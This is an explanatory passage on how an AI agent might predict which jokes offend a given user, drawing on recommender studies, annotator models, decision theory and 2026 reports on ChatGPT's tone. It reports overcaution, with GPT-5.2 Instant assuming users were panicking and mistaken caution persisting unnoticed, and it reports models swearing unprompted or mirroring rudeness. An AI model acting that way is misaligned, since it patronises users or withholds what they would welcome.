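Ruth and Owen have the same leaning, so a single sensitivity score could not distinguish between them, but the match does. If Owen then clicks +6, the prediction was off by 4 points, a fifth of the 20-point scale.

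Goldberg and colleagues' own program first has every visitor rate the same ten jokes. A statistical technique called principal component analysis then finds the weighted combinations of those ten ratings on which people differ most. Two combinations captured nearly half of the variation, so the program uses them as coordinates to place each visitor on a plane. It divides the plane into rectangles and predicts that a visitor will give a joke the average rating of the other people in the same rectangle. The researchers could not find an intuitive meaning for either combination.

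| How the program predicts a rating | Average error, as a share of the scale | In points |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses with a realistic spread | 0.282 | 5.6 |
| Rating of the one most similar person | 0.238 | 4.8 |
| The joke's average among everyone | 0.203 | 4.1 |
| Average of the 80 most similar people | 0.187 | 3.7 |
| Eigentaste | 0.187 | 3.7 |

Using a visitor's own ratings reduced the error by about 8%, or a third of a point, compared with predicting the same rating for everyone. Copying the ratings of the single most similar person was worse than predicting the same rating for everyone, because one person's ratings include that person's quirks and slips. The error fell as the program averaged the ratings of more people, up to about 80, then rose as it included people less like the visitor.

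Ratings partly reflect how a person uses the rating bar. Some people click near the ends and others stay in the middle. Lemire (2005) modified Eigentaste so that these habits no longer distorted its predictions, and the new version outperformed a version of the original by 20% on the Jester data. Knowing that someone rates every joke highly helps predict their ratings, but it doesn't show which jokes they prefer. No method can remove all of the remaining error, because people don't always rate the same joke the same way twice.

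### Friends and spouses against an algorithm

Even people who know each other well do not seem to predict better than an error of nearly four points. *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that recommender systems predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than strangers, friends or family members did.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one experiment in Valley News (2016). Researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives who had come together. Each person rated 12 jokes on a screen their partner could not see, then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. An algorithm also used four ratings to predict the rest, after learning from 454 people's ratings how ratings of different jokes were related. The visitors predicted fairly well, but the algorithm did better.

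*It's No Joke*, a blog post that quotes a Forbes article, reports a test of how well an algorithm and people could predict which jokes someone would find funny. The test used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. The algorithm was right 61% of the time and the people 57%. If each prediction was a choice between two jokes, random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so neither did much better than chance.

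The algorithm had hundreds of people's ratings of these same jokes, whereas a wife at the museum had only her own reactions and her husband's four ratings. That advantage has little to do with understanding a particular person. On Jester, a joke's general popularity accounted for most of the success in predicting ratings, and that may have been true here too. If a wife overestimated how much her husband would like a joke that nearly everyone found dull, she may have misjudged the joke's general appeal rather than his taste. The algorithm would lose its advantage with a joke that nobody had rated.

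The experiment also gave the partners little chance to use what they knew. Ruth's brother knows that their father died three weeks ago, so he would probably avoid the tax joke without consulting anyone's ratings. But knowing this would not help him guess how she would rate a dozen jokes picked by a researcher, unless one of them was about death.

Participants were nevertheless reluctant to rely on the recommender. *Recommendation as Generalization*, a paper on how people and algorithms make recommendations, cites Yeomans and colleagues' finding that most users still preferred jokes recommended by humans. Yeomans and colleagues attribute the reluctance partly to a belief that the way people make recommendations is easier to understand. A friend who tells Owen a joke about landlords can explain that he remembered the lost deposit. With Eigentaste, the only explanation would be that Owen falls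 into a certain rectangle on a plane with unnamed dimensions. Users of a conversational agent may not think about how it chose a joke until one offends them, which is when they would most want an explanation.

*Recommendation as Generalization* cites a 2008 study by Krishnan and colleagues in which strangers could outperform recommender systems for users with unusual tastes. Collaborative filtering depends on finding other people who react similarly, and someone who likes jokes about death but can't bear puns may have few matches. A stranger can still read the jokes this person likes and notice what they have in common.

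### Averaging the words someone finds funny

A program that uses a joke's text can make a prediction about a joke that nobody has rated. One simple method uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from which words appear near each other in a large collection of text. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists.

Gultchin and colleagues (2019), as described in De Ponte's *Jokes Aside* (2026), proposed representing a person's sense of humour as the average of the vectors of the words that person finds funny. A new word whose vector is close to this average should have a good chance of amusing the person. They built on an earlier study of about 5,000 nouns, which found that people consistently consider some words funnier than others. When Gultchin and colleagues grouped the vectors of people from several demographic groups, the groups showed different preferences.

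Suppose each vector has only two numbers. Owen laughs at "waddle" (0.8, 0.2) and "wobble" (0.6, 0.4), so his average is (0.7, 0.3). The program predicts that he will like "toddle" (0.7, 0.2) better than "invoice" (0.1, 0.9), even though no one has rated either word.

An average can also describe a taste that the person does not have. If Owen likes silly words for walking at (1, 0) and pompous legal words at (0, 1), his average is (0.5, 0.5), which may be close to words that are neither silly nor pompous. Keeping several averages for each person would reduce this problem but require more examples from them.

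Jokes are more complex than single words because the order of the words and the situation matter. In his own experiments, De Ponte used vectors for words and longer passages to measure features that are important in theories of puns, such as how far apart a pun's two meanings are. On a set of 521 jokes, his best model predicted the average star rating correctly 57.1% of the time, less than the 61.5% an earlier model had achieved with older measures. On a set of puns, his best result was 51.1%. One person's ratings are normally harder to predict than these averages. The low accuracy may be due more to the features he chose than to the vectors, since much larger models that also represent text as numbers can recognise jokes very accurately.

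### A number for each annotator

Language models can combine the text of a remark with a record of how one person has judged other remarks. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a record helps more than a demographic profile. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment or the safety of a chatbot's replies. The offensiveness ratings came from POPQUORN and the safety ratings from DICES.

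The researchers trained Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict how a particular person rated a text. They compared four kinds of input: the text alone; the text with the person's age, gender, race and education; the text with an arbitrary number identifying the person; and all of these together. A number such as 72 means nothing at first, but it appears repeatedly beside one person's ratings during training, so the model can come to associate it with that person's habits.

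When the model was tested on new texts rated by people it had seen in training, profiles listing traits such as age, gender and education improved its predictions on all five tasks. Identification numbers, which let the model learn from each person's own ratings, improved them much more. Adding a profile to the number made no substantial further difference.

Even the small benefit from profiles came mostly from identifying individual people. It was largest for people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, so the profile matched only them. Profiles did not consistently improve predictions for people with common combinations.

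The numbers helped especially with texts that divided people. Orlikowski and colleagues measured the gap between the model's predicted spread of ratings and the real one. The type of input made much less difference on texts where people mostly agreed. An agent mainly needs help with divisive texts, because a general standard is usually enough for the others.

But when the test used people the model had never encountered, profiles, numbers and the two combined did only about as well as the text alone. For a new user, the number 2,615 has no past ratings linked to it, and the model had apparently learned very little about how demographic groups judge texts that it could apply to a stranger.

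Identification numbers made Fleisig and colleagues' predictions worse, perhaps because each annotator had rated only about 20 comments. Annotators averaged at least 40 ratings in each of Orlikowski and colleagues' five collections. The two groups also used different models. A system clearly can learn a person's taste from past ratings, but it seems to need several dozen of them and a suitable way to use them.

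### Ten examples in a prompt

Developers can also skip the training and put a person's past ratings into a model's instructions. Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) did this in *ARTICLE* to identify unreliable annotators. For each annotator in two collections of social media comments, they gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, ten comments that the person had labelled offensive or not offensive and asked it to predict that person's other labels.

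Predictions scored below 0.45 on F1, where 1 is perfect, for about 30% of annotators in one collection and 45% in the other. Dutta and colleagues treated these annotators as inconsistent and removed them. Some of the labels are certainly strange. One annotator called "Can't wait to see you guys" offensive but did not object to a crude sexual joke about filling snack cakes.

However, a low score does not prove that someone is inconsistent. Ten examples may not include the subject a person feels strongly about, and a model this small may miss a pattern that would be obvious to a friend. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably distinguish justified disagreement from real inconsistency. They also repeated the test with Llama 3. About three-quarters of the annotators in the harder-to-predict half for one model were also in that half for the other, compared with the 50%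 expected by chance. So the difficulty isn't specific to one model, though both models were small and could miss the same patterns.

An agent can't exclude unpredictable users the way researchers can drop unpredictable annotators from a dataset. If the proportions were similar among Owen's colleagues, the method would fail for roughly a third to a half of them, and the agent would most need another way to learn the tastes of those people.

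### A judge with the opposite taste

*Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (Winter and Lakhany, 2026) tested a much stronger language model on humour instead of offence. It used the game's family edition, whose phrases are silly but clean. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict which of two phrases GPT-4o would judge funnier.

The researchers first looked for rounds in which each model reliably preferred a different phrase from the one the person chose, whatever the order of the options. They repeated the comparisons and removed unstable rounds until all the results were stable, which left 244. They used 97 of these as examples and 147 as the test. An agent that followed its own preferences would therefore get nearly every test round wrong.

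| What Claude received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| A request for the phrase it found funnier | 0.7% |
| A request for the phrase the judge would prefer | 19.0% |
| The same request, and the judge's name | 25.9% |
| The judge's 97 earlier choices | 72.8% |
| Those choices and the judge's reasons for them | 82.3% |

The judge's name improved the predictions, much as a demographic profile does, but left their accuracy far below the 50% expected from a coin flip. The judge's past choices helped much more, as they did in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment.

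These figures probably overstate how well Claude had learned the judge's taste. All 97 examples came from rounds in which the two models disagreed, so Claude could have noticed that the judge kept choosing the phrase Claude liked less, and reversed its own preference. Reversing every choice would have scored 99% on the test. The game also had only 11 prompts and 32 phrases, so the same phrases kept reappearing, and Claude could have learned that the judge liked some of them in general. Winter and Lakhany suggest testing the method with several judges, which would help show whether the predictions follow each judge's taste.

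The reasons may be the most useful part for an agent. Adding them to the same choices corrected 24 predictions and made 10 others wrong. Winter and Lakhany think a stated reason is easier to apply to new cases than a choice alone. If Owen rejects a joke about a phone call, the agent can't tell whether he dislikes jokes about phones, stammering or work. If he adds that he gets enough of that from strangers on the phone, the agent can also leave out similar jokes about ordering in restaurants.

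A human judge would be harder to predict than GPT-4o was here, because the researchers kept only rounds in which both models had stable preferences, and people's preferences are least stable for remarks they find borderline. Winter and Lakhany also used the family edition, partly because ruder cards might have made the models refuse or soften their answers, so their results don't show whether a model can predict what someone finds offensive.

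### A few weights for each user

Most users will never give an agent ninety-seven choices. One response is to describe each user with only a few numbers, which can be estimated from a handful of choices. User-LLM, which Winter and Lakhany mention among related work on adapting language models to individuals, represents a user by numbers derived from their past interactions.

A personal reward model gives each user their own weights, unlike an ordinary reward model. A simple version scores every reply on a few shared features, multiplies each score by the user's weight for that feature, and adds the results. Suppose a dry reply scores 3 for wit and 1 for gentleness, and a kind reply scores 1 for wit and 3 for gentleness. If Owen's weights are 1 for wit and 0.2 for gentleness, the dry reply gets a total of 3.2 for him and the kind reply gets 1.6.

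A standard formula converts the difference between two scores into the chance that the user prefers the higher one:

*P = 1 / (1 + e^−(3.2 − 1.6)) ≈ 0.83*

The program estimates the weights in this formula by showing Owen pairs of replies, recording which he chooses, and searching for the weights that make his choices most likely. If he chose the kind reply, the program would raise its estimate of his weight for gentleness relative to wit.

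When a user chooses between two replies, there are two possible outcomes, so five choices can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 kinds of user. That may be enough to separate people who like dry humour from people who don't, but it can't identify the particular subjects that offend each person unless those follow from their broader tastes.

The features limit the method too. If Ruth's comparisons were about emails and recipes, the program might correctly conclude that she likes dry wit, and then recommend the tax joke. Adjusting her weights for wit and gentleness could not capture that, for now, she enjoys dry jokes about everything except death.

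### From rating jokes to hearing them

Recommender designers call it a cold start when a system must make predictions about a person it has little or no data on. Jester had this problem at first, so Goldberg and colleagues asked 80 friends and students to rate the first 40 jokes. After that, every new visitor had to rate a fixed set of jokes before getting recommendations. People went to Jester to read jokes, so they had little reason to mind. Ruth wants to know how long to keep her father's papers, and it would be inappropriate for an agent to ask her to rate ten jokes first.

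The jokes that would teach an agent the most about a person's taste are also risky to test. Goldberg and colleagues chose their first fixed set of jokes partly for how widely people's ratings varied, since a joke that everyone likes doesn't help distinguish one person's taste from another's. In information theory, the answer to a yes-or-no question carries 1 bit of information if both answers are equally likely, but only about 0.29 bits on average if one answer is 95% likely. An agent would therefore learn more than three times as much, on average, from a joke with a 50% chance of offending Ruth as from one with a 5% chance.

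Even after the first conversation, an agent gets few explicit ratings, whereas the average Jester user rated 46 jokes on a bar with about 200 distinguishable positions. Someone talking to an agent may type "haha" now and then, but how much the agent can infer from such remarks is a separate problem.

An agent also composes most of its jokes on the spot, so nobody has rated them. The collaborative filtering formula therefore has no leaning or traits for a new joke, and only the overall mean and the person's leaning remain. With the invented numbers above, it would predict a rating of +1.5 from Owen for every new joke, whether it was a pun about cheese or an insult about his speech.

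Programs that use the text can tell those two apart, but they may miss small changes that matter a great deal. Suppose the agent said that Ruth's papers would become "her daughter's hobby" instead of "somebody else's hobby". The two versions would probably have similar vectors, but Ruth is herself a daughter sorting through a dead parent's papers, so the revised joke describes her own situation almost exactly.

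The usual measures of success also hide rare but serious mistakes. If one program is wrong by 3 points on each of a hundred jokes, and another is wrong by 2 points on ninety-nine and by 18 on the last, the second has the lower average error (2.16 against 3). It would win a comparison like Goldberg and colleagues', but Ruth would be better off with the first program if the last joke is the one about death.

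Rare offences are hard to measure and hard to learn from. If one joke in fifty would seriously offend Ruth, twenty randomly chosen jokes have a 67% chance of including none of those, and her record would then look like that of someone who is never offended. Other people's reactions in Jester can't supply the missing information, because its creators tried to keep highly offensive jokes out of the original set.

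Skewed ratings can also make people look more alike than they are. Goldberg and colleagues describe an earlier system called GroupLens, whose users rated jokes from an online newsgroup. Three-quarters of the jokes got the lowest possible rating, which inflated the measured agreement between users. Data on offence can mislead in the same way when hardly anyone is offended, as with many of the HaHackathon tweets.

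Finally, nearly all these ratings concern texts addressed to someone else or to nobody in particular. The museum visitors read jokes that a researcher had chosen for everyone, and the annotators judged comments that strangers had written to each other. When an agent teases Owen about a typo, he is both the audience and the target, and he may wonder what the agent has noticed about him. His ratings of five hundred jokes about politicians and other people's weddings might not reveal how he would take one about his own stammer.

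## What can an agent tell from the conversation itself?

The tax assistant has no ratings from Owen, but it has his messages. They have a subject and a purpose, and they may contain swearing, jokes or a reaction to something the agent wrote earlier. This information helps only to the extent that people who would mind a joke write differently from people who wouldn't.

### Swearing

Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 300 object to jokes about death. Half of those 300 swear when they chat, and so do 60% of the other 700. That makes 150 objectors and 420 others who swear, so if the agent sees a user swear, the chance that this user objects is 150 in 570, or about 26%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts the calculation on one line:

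*P(objects | swears) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.26*

The risk was 30% before the user swore and is 26% after, so an agent that found the tax joke too risky before has hardly any more reason to tell it now.

The result depends on the ratio between the two rates, not on how common swearing is. If only 25% of objectors and 30% of the others swore, the result would still be 26%. The table applies the same rule to other cues, again with invented rates.

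| What the agent sees | Objectors who do this | Others who do this | Chance that this user objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swearword | 50% | 60% | 26% |
| No swearword | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| The user's own joke about death | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| A mention of a recent death in the family | 10% | 4% | 52% |

A user's own joke about death is much better evidence than swearing that the user will accept such jokes, because people who object to them rarely make them. But only about 15% of these users ever make one, so the agent usually has to decide without that evidence. If the user mentions a recent death, the estimated chance that they will object rises a good deal, but the agent's prediction is still little better than a coin toss because some mourners welcome such jokes.

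An agent learns little more from twenty swearwords than from one, because someone who has sworn once is likely to swear again whatever he thinks of jokes about death. A program that treated each swearword as fresh evidence would multiply the odds of the user objecting by 0.5/0.6 twenty times and wrongly conclude that the chance was only 1%.

Swearing is probably a weak cue in reality too to whether a user will accept a joke about illness, because swearing breaks a rule about which words to use, while the joke breaks a rule about which subjects to joke about. Owen can swear at printers and still not want to hear a joke about medical scans. He may even swear more than usual in the week of his bad scan, when he would accept fewer jokes.

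People also swear at chatbots for reasons unrelated to humour. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted their chatbots. According to *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (NEWStalk 870, 2026), complaints that contain profanity are less likely to get fixed, so some of the people swearing have a problem that the agent hasn't solved and are unlikely to want a joke from it.

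Others may be rude on purpose to get better answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* describes a Penn State study in which OpenAI's GPT-4o did better on 50 multiple-choice questions as the researchers worded them more rudely. If a user who has read about that study starts calling the agent an idiot, the agent can't infer his taste in jokes from the insults.

### The user's own jokes

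When Owen types "I'd phone the tax office, but I've only got an hour", he is joking about his stammer. The agent could reply that the tax office closes at five, so he should start saying hello now. Owen chose when to bring up his stammer and which part of it to laugh at, and he knows that he doesn't despise himself. He doesn't have that control over the agent's joke, and he can't be sure that the agent doesn't despise him. He may also have joked about his stammer before anyone else could, or in the hope that the agent would say it didn't matter.

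People who tease often misjudge how the other person sees it. Kruger, Gordon and Kuban (2006), in *Intentions in Teasing*, found that teasers tended to regard a tease as more playful and less hurtful than its target did. The teasers knew that they meant well, but this was less obvious to the targets. Similarly, an agent's developers may know that they trained it to be friendly, but a user sees only the text on the screen.

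An agent may be unable to tell that a sentence is a joke. *Egocentrism Over E-Mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments on how well people think they convey tone and emotion in writing. People who e-mailed sarcastic remarks expected readers to recognise the sarcasm more often than the readers did. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of escaping one's own point of view. A writer "hears" the sarcasm while typing and finds it hard to imagine the words without that tone.

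A user who thinks his sarcasm is clearer than it is sees no reason to add "only joking". If he writes "great, another form", he may be inviting the agent to share a joke about bureaucracy, or he may be fed up. An agent that mistakes the complaint for banter will tease a man who is already annoyed. The agent's own sarcasm can be misread in the same way, since the user can't hear a tone of voice either.

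### Subject, task and signs of distress

An agent can tell from the subject of a conversation that some jokes might offend the user, but not which ones. If Ruth had asked about "my late father's tax records", the agent would have known that a joke about death might be about her own loss. It still wouldn't have known whether she was someone who jokes while grieving. Other subjects are weaker evidence about the user. A person who asks about stammering may stammer, teach a child who does, or be writing a play.

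The user's task mainly helps an agent judge whether a joke is appropriate. An agent doesn't need to know anything about a nurse's sense of humour to avoid making a pun while she is checking a dose. Some tasks invite jokes, but only of certain kinds. A novelist who asks for a roast of her book has agreed to jokes about her dialogue, but probably not about her divorce, even if the agent can guess from the book that she had one. A man writing a eulogy may want jokes in the speech without wanting the agent to joke about the task of writing it.

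Signs of distress are a good reason to hold back, if the agent can recognise them. Ruth's question about records contains none, and many users who seem distressed are fine. Suppose that 5% of users are distressed, and a program flags 80% of them but also 10% of everybody else. Out of 1,000 users, it flags 40 who are distressed and 95 who aren't, so about seven in ten of the users it flags aren't distressed.

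OpenAI faced complaints of this kind in early 2026. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-5.3 Instant Update With Less 'Cringe,' Fewer Hallucinations* quotes a news report that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could be overbearing or make unfounded assumptions about what users intended or felt. Entrepreneur reported that some users felt "infantilized" when they only wanted information and ChatGPT assumed they were panicking. Some cancelled their subscriptions over the tone. In March OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant and said it "reduces the cringe".

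Users could complain about this kind of over-caution because, unlike a missing joke, they can see it. The reports don't include how many people found the same tone comforting, and those people had less reason to post about it.

### Stored memory

Memory can supply facts missing from the current conversation. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant could draw on a user's past chats, files and Gmail, at first only for paying subscribers. With access to Ruth's e-mail, an agent might find the undertaker's invoice and drop the tax joke. That would help, but the invoice wouldn't show whether she and her brother have been joking about the funeral ever since.

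Old chats can also mislead the agent. Owen's may contain two years of jokes about death and nothing about the scan, because he hasn't told anyone about it. They may also contain requests he made for other people. If he once asked for filthy limericks for a friend's stag night and cut the two worst, a stored note that he "enjoys crude humour" leaves out the friend, the occasion and the cuts. The agent may then apply the note when helping him write a letter to his landlord.

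An agent can offend a user by using what it remembers about them. If it told Ruth that it had left out a joke because of her father, she might wonder how it knew, and some people would find the explanation more upsetting than the joke.

### Silence, politeness and jokes never told

Owen's reactions to earlier jokes would be the most direct evidence of his taste, but the agent may learn little from them. For example, suppose the agent tells the tax joke to all 1,000 users and offends the 300 who object.

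| Reply | Offended users | Other users | Share of these replies that come from offended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complains | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Types "haha" | 30 | 210 | 13% |
| Doesn't mention the joke | 240 | 490 | 33% |

The numbers are invented, but they allow for the polite laughter and unspoken displeasure that McTernan describes. A complaint shows conclusively that the user was offended, but only 3% of users complain, so a developer who counted complaints would miss nine-tenths of the offence. Silence is by far the most common reply, and it raises the estimated chance of offence only from 30% to 33%.

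The wording of a reply may not help much either. "Very funny" can be praise or a reprimand, and the e-mail experiments suggest that people who mean it as a reprimand will overestimate how obvious that is. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, a 2026 study from Lancaster University, cites research by Strachan and colleagues (2024) in which AI models did poorly at detecting unintended insults. The models avoided firm conclusions about what a speaker had meant, even when there were hints that the remark had hurt someone. Newer models may be better at detecting such hints, but only if the user types them.

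A company could learn more from what users do afterwards. It could add the joke to a random half of its conversations and compare how many users in each half came back. This would measure the joke's average effect but not its effect on Ruth, and the average might be close to zero if the joke drove some users away and made others more likely to return.

An agent that never tells a risky joke gets no reaction to one. If it wrongly believes that Owen dislikes jokes about death, it keeps to puns, and his polite replies make him seem satisfied and the policy seem sensible. The opposite mistake is easier to discover. If the agent wrongly believes that he accepts jokes about his stammer, it will eventually tell one, and he may object. Mistaken caution therefore tends to last longer than mistaken boldness, unless the user provides the missing evidence himself, as Owen would by telling a joke about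 death.

### ChatGPT starts to swear

In August 2026 people began to report that ChatGPT was swearing at odd moments. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays a report by Business Insider, describes a recipe with an expletive in the line about thinly sliced green onions. Another answer contained profanity about an outage at GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code. Neither task calls for swearing, though a programmer affected by the outage might find it fitting.

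Around the time of the reports, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (6 August 2026) that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default model on its Free and Go plans that week. OpenAI declined to comment on the swearing, so nobody outside the company knows whether the new model caused it or whether OpenAI intended it.

Many users suspected mirroring, in which an agent adopts the tone and vocabulary the user has just used. Alexis Boger, who uses ChatGPT for work and recipes, told Business Insider that it had started to copy her profanity-laced style. It suggested "big ass kolaches" (filled pastries). TechRadar's senior AI editor gave a similar explanation in *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*. He had written "God damn" while complaining about characters in a television series, but ChatGPT was the first to use the f-word.

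He pointed out that OpenAI had just updated its Model Spec, which lets context override the default against swearing. But that rule was already in the 2025 version, so it can't by itself explain a change in August 2026.

Mirroring might explain why some users saw more swearing than others, but it doesn't by itself explain a change in August, because users had sworn at ChatGPT for years before then. Either the model or its instructions had changed, or people had started to notice and share examples. Reports from users who swear are also weaker evidence of mirroring than they seem, because a model that swore at everyone would swear at them too, and they would naturally conclude that it was copying them.

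Reports from people who don't swear are more useful for testing whether ChatGPT is mirroring its users. In *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, an article on the Russian site Lifehacker, Вильтовский quotes a Reddit user who ruled out mirroring because he had never used swear words with ChatGPT. If he is right, mirroring can't be the whole explanation. But people don't remember every message they have typed, and they differ on what counts as swearing. The TechRadar editor wrote that ChatGPT had used the f-word before he had sworn at all, then immediately afterwards mentioned his own "God damn". Only OpenAI has the logs to compare how often the model swore at users who did and didn't swear first.

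A model can swear without a user's example. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) covers a report by the analysis firm Vals, which searched the transcripts of 102 models for a short list of swearwords. Models trained after July 2026 swore more than earlier ones, though 88 of the 102 never swore. Almost all of the swearing was in the reasoning a model writes before its answer, usually when the model was stuck. Attempts that contained swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% of all attempts. Getting stuck probably doesn't explain the swearing in the green onion recipe, because a recipe isn't a hard problem and hardly any of the swearing Vals found reached the final answers.

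People who saw the same change in ChatGPT disagreed about it. One Reddit user told Business Insider that, as an Australian, they found the conversations much more natural. The TechRadar editor also preferred the new tone but expected others wouldn't. Boger found the swearing a bit excessive at first, but it later seemed to taper off. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT est de plus en plus grossier* mentions users who loved the tone and also reports that the swearing later eased. *চ্যাটজিপিটির উত্তরে কেন গালাগাল বাড়ছে*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, reports that many users disliked the change.

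None of these reports includes a count of how many people were on each side, and a few dozen posts can't represent the billion people who OpenAI says use ChatGPT every week. The posts do show that a user's own swearing is an unreliable guide to how they'll react when ChatGPT swears. Boger swears freely and still thought that ChatGPT overdid it, perhaps because she hadn't expected a recipe assistant to talk like her.

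### Carried along by the tone

Linguists describe mirroring in human conversation as a pressure to match the other person's politeness or rudeness, for example by answering an insult with an insult. Language models learn from text that people wrote under that pressure, and they generate each reply from the conversation so far. But developers then train them to be civil. The Lancaster study tested how models with this training respond in a long, very rude conversation.

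The researchers used transcripts of five real arguments about parking that someone present had filmed and posted on YouTube. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 everything the people had said so far and asked for the most plausible response by the next speaker. They scored each turn by counting insulting phrases and rude words and checking whether it addressed "you", adjusting for length.

ChatGPT's turns were about half a point less rude than the real ones overall, but they became ruder as the arguments went on. They rose by an estimated 0.08 points per turn, or about one point every twelve turns. The printed uncertainty range, 0.1 to 0.14, doesn't include that estimate and is probably a misprint. If the lower end should be 0.01, the rise could be very small. By the later turns, though, ChatGPT produced lines such as "you speccy little gobshite" and a threat to scratch someone's car.

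*ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports on a Lancaster study in which ChatGPT wrote lines for angry people. Nobody had insulted ChatGPT itself, although the headline could suggest that it was quarrelling with its users. A good prediction of what angry people will say next should get ruder as they do. At certain points, ChatGPT asked the researchers to confirm that the work was academic. The study also cites an experiment by Quan and Chen (2025) in which ChatGPT 4.0 engaged less with rude prompts than with polite ones but was not clearly rude in reply. The Lancaster result therefore shows that the tone of a long conversation can shift what a model writes despite its training, but it is only indirect evidence about how a model treats someone who swears at it.

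Sarcasm and other indirect rudeness appeared in 27% of ChatGPT's turns and 9% of the real ones. An agent that replaces swearwords with indirect rudeness isn't necessarily safer. In a small earlier study, people tended to rate unconventional rudeness as worse than the standard kind. Sarcastic turns in the parking arguments got milder replies, but that may not mean they hurt less, since some offended people go quiet.

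Mirroring can also distort the evidence an agent relies on. If the agent swears slightly more strongly than the user, as ChatGPT did with the TechRadar editor, the user may feel pressure to match it. His swearing then looks like more evidence that he likes swearing, when he is partly copying the agent. After ten such exchanges, both may be using language neither would have used at the start, and the user may be going along out of politeness.

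A conversation's tone can mislead a model about a particular person. In one argument over parking, two men had been trading insults and threats when a woman joined in. ChatGPT's line for her was "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone." The real woman said "Excuse me" and asked one of the men if he could please move.

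## What should an agent do when it cannot tell?

An agent will often have only a rough probability that a joke would offend, and it still has to choose, because leaving the joke out is also a choice. Decision theory offers a rule. Let *p* be the chance that the joke offends this user, *G* the gain if the user welcomes it, and *L* the loss if it offends. If saying nothing counts as 0, telling the joke is worth on average

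*(1 − p)G − pL*

This is above 0 only when

*p < G / (G + L)*

If offending a user is nine times as bad as pleasing one is good, the agent should hold back when the chance of offence is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. In the earlier example, a user who swore had a 26% chance of objecting to jokes about death. Telling that user the tax joke has an expected value of 0.74 × 1 − 0.26 × 9 = −1.6, so the agent should hold back. About three in four such users would not have objected, so the agent will be over-cautious with them even when it follows the rule correctly.

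The answer depends heavily on the ratio of loss to gain.

| Loss compared with gain | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 2 times | 33% |
| 3 times | 25% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |

Two developers could agree that the risk of offence is 26% and still disagree about whether the agent should tell the joke, because one thinks offence is twice as bad as a laugh is good and the other thinks it is nine times as bad. A bank might reasonably choose a higher ratio than a company that sells a party game. The ratio also varies between users and subjects. Owen might forget a poor joke about landlords within a minute, while Ruth might remember the tax joke for years.

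The rule allows slightly too many jokes because it assumes that everyone who isn't offended is pleased. If 6% of users would take offence, 50% would enjoy the joke and the rest would be indifferent, the expected value of telling it is 0.5 − 0.06 × 9 = −0.04. The risk of offence is below 10%, but too few users would enjoy the joke to justify telling it.

### Asking first

The agent could ask, "Do you mind jokes about death?" Suppose we subtract 0.2 for the interruption. If the answer is reliable, the agent tells the joke only to the 74% who welcome it, so asking is worth 0.74 − 0.2 = 0.54. By the same arithmetic, asking is better than telling the joke outright when the risk is above about 2%, and better than silence when the risk is below 80%. An agent that trusted these figures would ask before almost every joke, which would soon annoy its users.

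Real questions do worse, partly because they spoil the joke. Someone who has just agreed to hear a joke about death expects one, and the tax line is funny largely because it arrives in the middle of a dull answer. The question can also hurt Ruth if she has mentioned her father, because it shows her that the agent was considering a joke about him.

People also misjudge what they will find offensive. Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators often contradicted their own earlier labels for the same tweet. They could read the tweet each time, whereas Ruth would have to predict her reaction to a joke she hasn't heard. If one in five users who would object to the joke says yes to it by mistake, and one in five who would enjoy it says no, the agent pleases 59% of users and offends 5%.

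| What the agent does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Tells the joke | −1.60 |
| Says nothing | 0 |
| Asks, and the answer is reliable | +0.54 |
| Asks, but the question halves the fun | +0.17 |
| Asks, but one answer in five is wrong | −0.08 |

If both problems occur together, the risk of offence is still about 8% after the user says yes, but the spoiled joke is worth a risk of only about 5%. The agent should then withhold the joke even though the user has just agreed to hear it, so it shouldn't have asked.

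Asking makes more sense when one answer covers many jokes. If the answers are just as unreliable but ten similar jokes are to come, the agent subtracts the 0.2 for asking only once, and asking is worth about +1.04. This works only if people who accept one of the ten jokes tend to accept the others. Asking is pointless if no answer would change what the agent does. For example, the agent shouldn't make a pun while the nurse is checking a dose, even if she loves puns, so it has no reason to ask whether she likes them.

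OpenAI has given developers advice on a similar problem with tasks. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested instructions tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working, but to check with the user before doing anything irreversible. Telling a joke is also irreversible, but it rarely matters enough to justify interrupting the user, as deleting a file would. The guide also describes a tool that lets the model ask the user a question while it carries on with other work. That would reduce the time lost waiting for an answer, but asking first would still spoil the joke's surprise.

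### A cautious default

An agent that knows nothing about a user can leave out jokes about death, illness and other subjects that many people mind. The decision rule supports this whenever the general risk is above the threshold. The drawback is that people like Owen miss jokes they would enjoy.

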